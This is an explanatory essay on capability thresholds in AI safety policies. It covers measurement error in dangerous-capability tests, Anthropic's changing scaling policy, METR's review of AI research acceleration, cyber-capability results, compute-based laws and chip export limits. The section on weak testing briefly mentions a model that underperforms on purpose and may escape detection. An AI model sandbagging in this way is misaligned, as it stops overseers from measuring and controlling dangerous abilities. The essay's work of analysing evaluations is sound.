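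With 4 points of growth, 3 hidden points and a random error of 5, the margin is about 15 points and the warning level is 55. A safe model at 60 would cause a false alarm about two times in three. Averaging four independent runs halves the random error and reduces the margin to 11 points. Better testing therefore lets a company release more safe models without increasing the number of dangerous models it misses.

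The company also has to say in advance how it will combine the runs. If the warning level is 65 and a model's true ability is 72, a single run will score below 65, and so miss the danger, 8% of the time. The average of four runs will fall below 65 0.3% of the time, but the lowest of the four will do so 29% of the time.

### Why a company might test weakly

Raising a score on an ordinary benchmark takes work, but a company can lower a score on a test of dangerous abilities just by leaving things out, which can take less work than testing properly. For example, if a model breaks into a system on 20% of attempts, a company that allows one attempt per system will report a 20% success rate, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts will succeed 89% of the time.

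Anthropic disclosed some gaps of this kind in October 2024, in a review of its first year under the policy. Some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. Tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because the company couldn't confidently predict it with its methods. The latest round of tests had also finished three days late. Anthropic judged that these gaps had created at most minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush.

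A team short of time would leave the same gaps, and the three-day delay went into better elicitation, so the gaps don't prove a motive. But an outsider who saw only the final scores couldn't have told whether they were deliberate, so a release criterion should specify the number of attempts, the tools and the effort required in testing. It also has to deal with a model that underperforms on purpose, which even good prompting may not reveal.

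Companies can also read an unclear result as "below the line". Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching a higher line would have required very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, lists this among the company's own justifications for changing the policy. Anthropic didn't always act on the incentive. It activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and it says it has added them as a precaution in unclear cases. But it also describes their cost as reasonable, so its willingness to add them is weak evidence of what it would do if a result near the line meant stopping work.

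### One policy through its versions

The original policy of September 2023 was a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks acceptable. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had always allowed exceptions. At first it covered only extreme emergencies, but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

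A company can change the required safeguards as well as the threshold that triggers them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic activated ASL-3 the same month. The company called the revision minor and published it, but an outsider can't tell whether it corrected a bad requirement or made a deadline easier to meet.

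On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that threshold and kept only a more demanding one.

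Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, capability lines were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available. Second, the company thought the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, it expected the safeguards for higher levels to be very hard or even impossible for one company to achieve alone.

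Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as current on December 2. It differs from the old policy in what happens when safeguards fall short:

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| If adequate safeguards aren't ready | Don't train or deploy the model | Explain whether the benefits justify the risk |
| Strongest safeguards | Company commitments, with an escape clause | Recommendations for the whole industry |
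| Automated AI research | Separate lines for entry-level work and dramatic acceleration | One line, at replacing all researchers or doubling the pace of progress |

Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskiest ones it uses internally. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. It promises that if it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.

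Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of the AI governance research centre GovAI, were critical at first but became more positive. Their main worry is that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A report that admits a high risk and justifies deployment anyway won't get the same reaction as a company stopping work, which would be a credible warning. Other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, might now weaken their own without adding reports.

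They argue in the policy's favour that being honest about constraints is better than making a promise nobody would keep. If Anthropic had kept the old text and used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Existing safeguards also stay in place, and the reports cover internal models, which can be dangerous before release. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

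Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal that illustrates that objection. In February 2026, the company set itself the goal of finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty. It declared the goal met on October 6, almost three months early. The target was fairly specific, and comparing results with outsiders' makes it harder to fudge, but Anthropic wrote the goal, ran the comparison and judged the outcome.

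### When the estimate lands on the line

The threshold for automated AI research is an example of a cutoff that falls within the measurement error. One way to meet it is for AI progress to become twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, partly because AI is doing the research. Anthropic defines "twice as fast" as two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, a year at double speed brings about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

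The baseline matters as much as the factor of two. Version 3.0 compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024. Version 3.4 requires double both the expected pace and the fastest extended pace that Anthropic has seen without major contributions from AI. If average progress had been 10 points a year on some scale and the fastest stretch 14, this change would raise the threshold from 20 points a year to 28. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this threshold as one of two that had changed since the previous report.

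METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) explains how close the judgement was: Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

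In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR's wider investigation found a speed-up by a factor of about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the same investigation that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the project and was giving a personal view.

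If that range is a 90% interval and the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, an estimate below about 1.3 would give 95% confidence that the true figure was under 2, and an estimate above about 3 would give 95% confidence that it was over 2. An estimate in between would support neither conclusion with that confidence, so a company that wanted to be warned in time would have had to act when its estimate reached about 1.3.

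On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold covers a doubling that the company observes or expects. Zinner thinks the wording makes sense because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

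The declaration fits the argument that companies are more honest about crossing a line when the consequences are milder, because under version 3.4 it doesn't require a pause. It does require more security work, central records of AI development and, if the public report leaves out important information, an outside review. The policy lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information. Under earlier, stricter terms, Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it neither did so nor redacted anything.

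Three weeks later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Version 3.4 allowed the company to do this but didn't require it. The pause shows that Anthropic was willing to pause without a commitment, but critics of the rewrite can still object that the company is free to end the pause as it chooses.

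### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. Like Anthropic, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

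In cybersecurity, the Critical level applies when a model can independently find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about) across many well-defended systems. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave Astra this rating at the start of September. The company's declaration shows that a developer will sometimes rate its own model above a threshold even when that result is unwelcome.

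Outside evidence followed in December from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. The network, *Zero Energy*, had no deliberately planted way in, so a model had to find a route the designers hadn't intended. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 it completed before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

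Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is appropriate when testing against a capability line because the developer needs to know what the safeguards have to stop. The result supports a high rating, but a test on one simulated network can't show that a model could do the same to many well-defended real ones.

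The test is a poor basis for a warning level, because the success rate went from 0% to 100% between the models AISI tested. A company that planned to prepare safeguards once a model succeeded 30% of the time would have had no warning. Measuring how far each failed attempt got could have shown that Sol was getting closer to success. A perfect record also can't distinguish the two Astra models. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. Time and cost can still distinguish models that always succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

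Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards, and sets a lower alert threshold for early-warning tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind concluded that the model hadn't reached the critical level but that a later version might within months, so it tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards. Reaching the alert threshold triggers preparation rather than blocking a release, so the company has less motive to overlook it.

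### Legal lines based on training compute

Legislators usually can't write a law around an ability that experts struggle to measure. They have instead used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer performs to train a model. A standard estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Its developer must then test it for such risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the line if they have a similar impact.

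California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers above it must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those that also pass a second cutoff, annual revenue of more than $500 million, must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to the California law and set a start date of January 1, 2027.

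These legal thresholds determine who has to test, publish and report, but none of them directly forbids releasing a model. SB 53 also lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for its legal duties.

A developer can sometimes stay under a compute line with little loss of quality. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens uses about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the European line of 10^25. Training on 2 trillion fewer tokens brings it down to 0.9 × 10^25 and makes the model slightly worse. A developer planning a model ten times larger would have to give up far more quality to get under the line, so it has little reason to try. Any bunching just below the line should therefore come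 from companies whose planned models are close to it, including those that adapt other companies' models. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that adapts a model as the provider of a new one only if its changes use more than about a third of the original training compute.

Detecting developers who keep training compute just below a legal threshold is harder than finding salespeople just above a quota, because many developers don't publish their compute. Outsiders estimate it from a model's size, data and hardware. If those estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction, a tight cluster of models at 0.95 × 10^25 operations would spread from about 0.5 to 2 × 10^25, and about half would appear to be above a 10^25 threshold. Investigators would need the companies' own records, or a comparison of plans from before and after a law took effect.

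A fixed compute threshold also corresponds to more capable models as methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, a developer can match a model at the European threshold with a third of the compute after one year and a ninth after two. The threshold then misses models as capable as those it was meant to cover. Meanwhile, spending on compute has been rising, so more developers cross the threshold. Legislators have to update the number or, as the European law does, give regulators the power to update it.

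### Chips designed to fit under a limit

American export controls are a clear case of companies designing products around a legal limit. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that reached both a limit on computing performance and a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia's A100 reached both, so the company made the A800 for China, with the same computing performance but a data speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It later did much the same with the more powerful H100, selling a version called the H800.

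A year later the government dropped the limit on data speed and adopted a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. One of the new thresholds was 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, ran at 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 148 × 16 = 2,368, or 1.3% below the threshold.

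The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, which the new measure didn't count. It could deliver about 4 terabytes of data per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, and this speed matters a great deal when a finished model generates answers. The rule had reduced the chip's computing performance but didn't limit all its uses equally. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, then allowed sales again that summer.

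Nvidia complied with the law throughout. A chip designer can choose a specification almost exactly, knows the cutoff in advance and gains a whole market by staying under it. People bunch most tightly at a cutoff under these conditions. A model developer controls training compute almost as precisely, but has much less control over what the model will be able to do. This makes it harder to design a model whose abilities fall just under a cutoff, but easier to misreport those abilities through weak testing.

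### The case for drawing lines anyway

Outsiders can check whether a developer has crossed a fixed cutoff. An auditor can look through the developer's computing records to see whether it used more than 10^25 operations, or rerun a test and count the successes. A claim that a model's benefits justify its risks is much harder to check, because two honest people can weigh the same evidence differently.

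Cutoffs also make a company decide on a safeguard before it knows how much the safeguard will cost. Anthropic says its early policy pushed it to build better classifiers because staff treated the safeguards as launch requirements. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. A company can still rewrite its own policy, but not quietly if it has to publish the changes, as Anthropic does with marked-up copies.

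A shared cutoff can also help competitors keep an agreement to wait. Suppose a company gains 5 by breaking the agreement and loses 20 if the others find out. On average, it benefits from breaking the agreement only if the chance of detection is below 25%. If the cutoff is clear, an inspector only has to find evidence that the company crossed it. A vague cutoff lowers the effective chance of detection, because the company can admit what it did and still deny that it crossed the cutoff.

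The developments that worry companies most are the hardest to write limits for. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. If legislators set that limit at double the earlier pace of progress, inspectors would have to enforce a line that METR, even with unusually deep access to one company, could not locate precisely. METR could only say that the company was somewhere between clearly short of the line and well past it. Legislators might have to limit something easier to count, such as the compute that AI systems may use for research without human approval. Companies could then redesign their work to fit under that limit, as Nvidia did with its chips.
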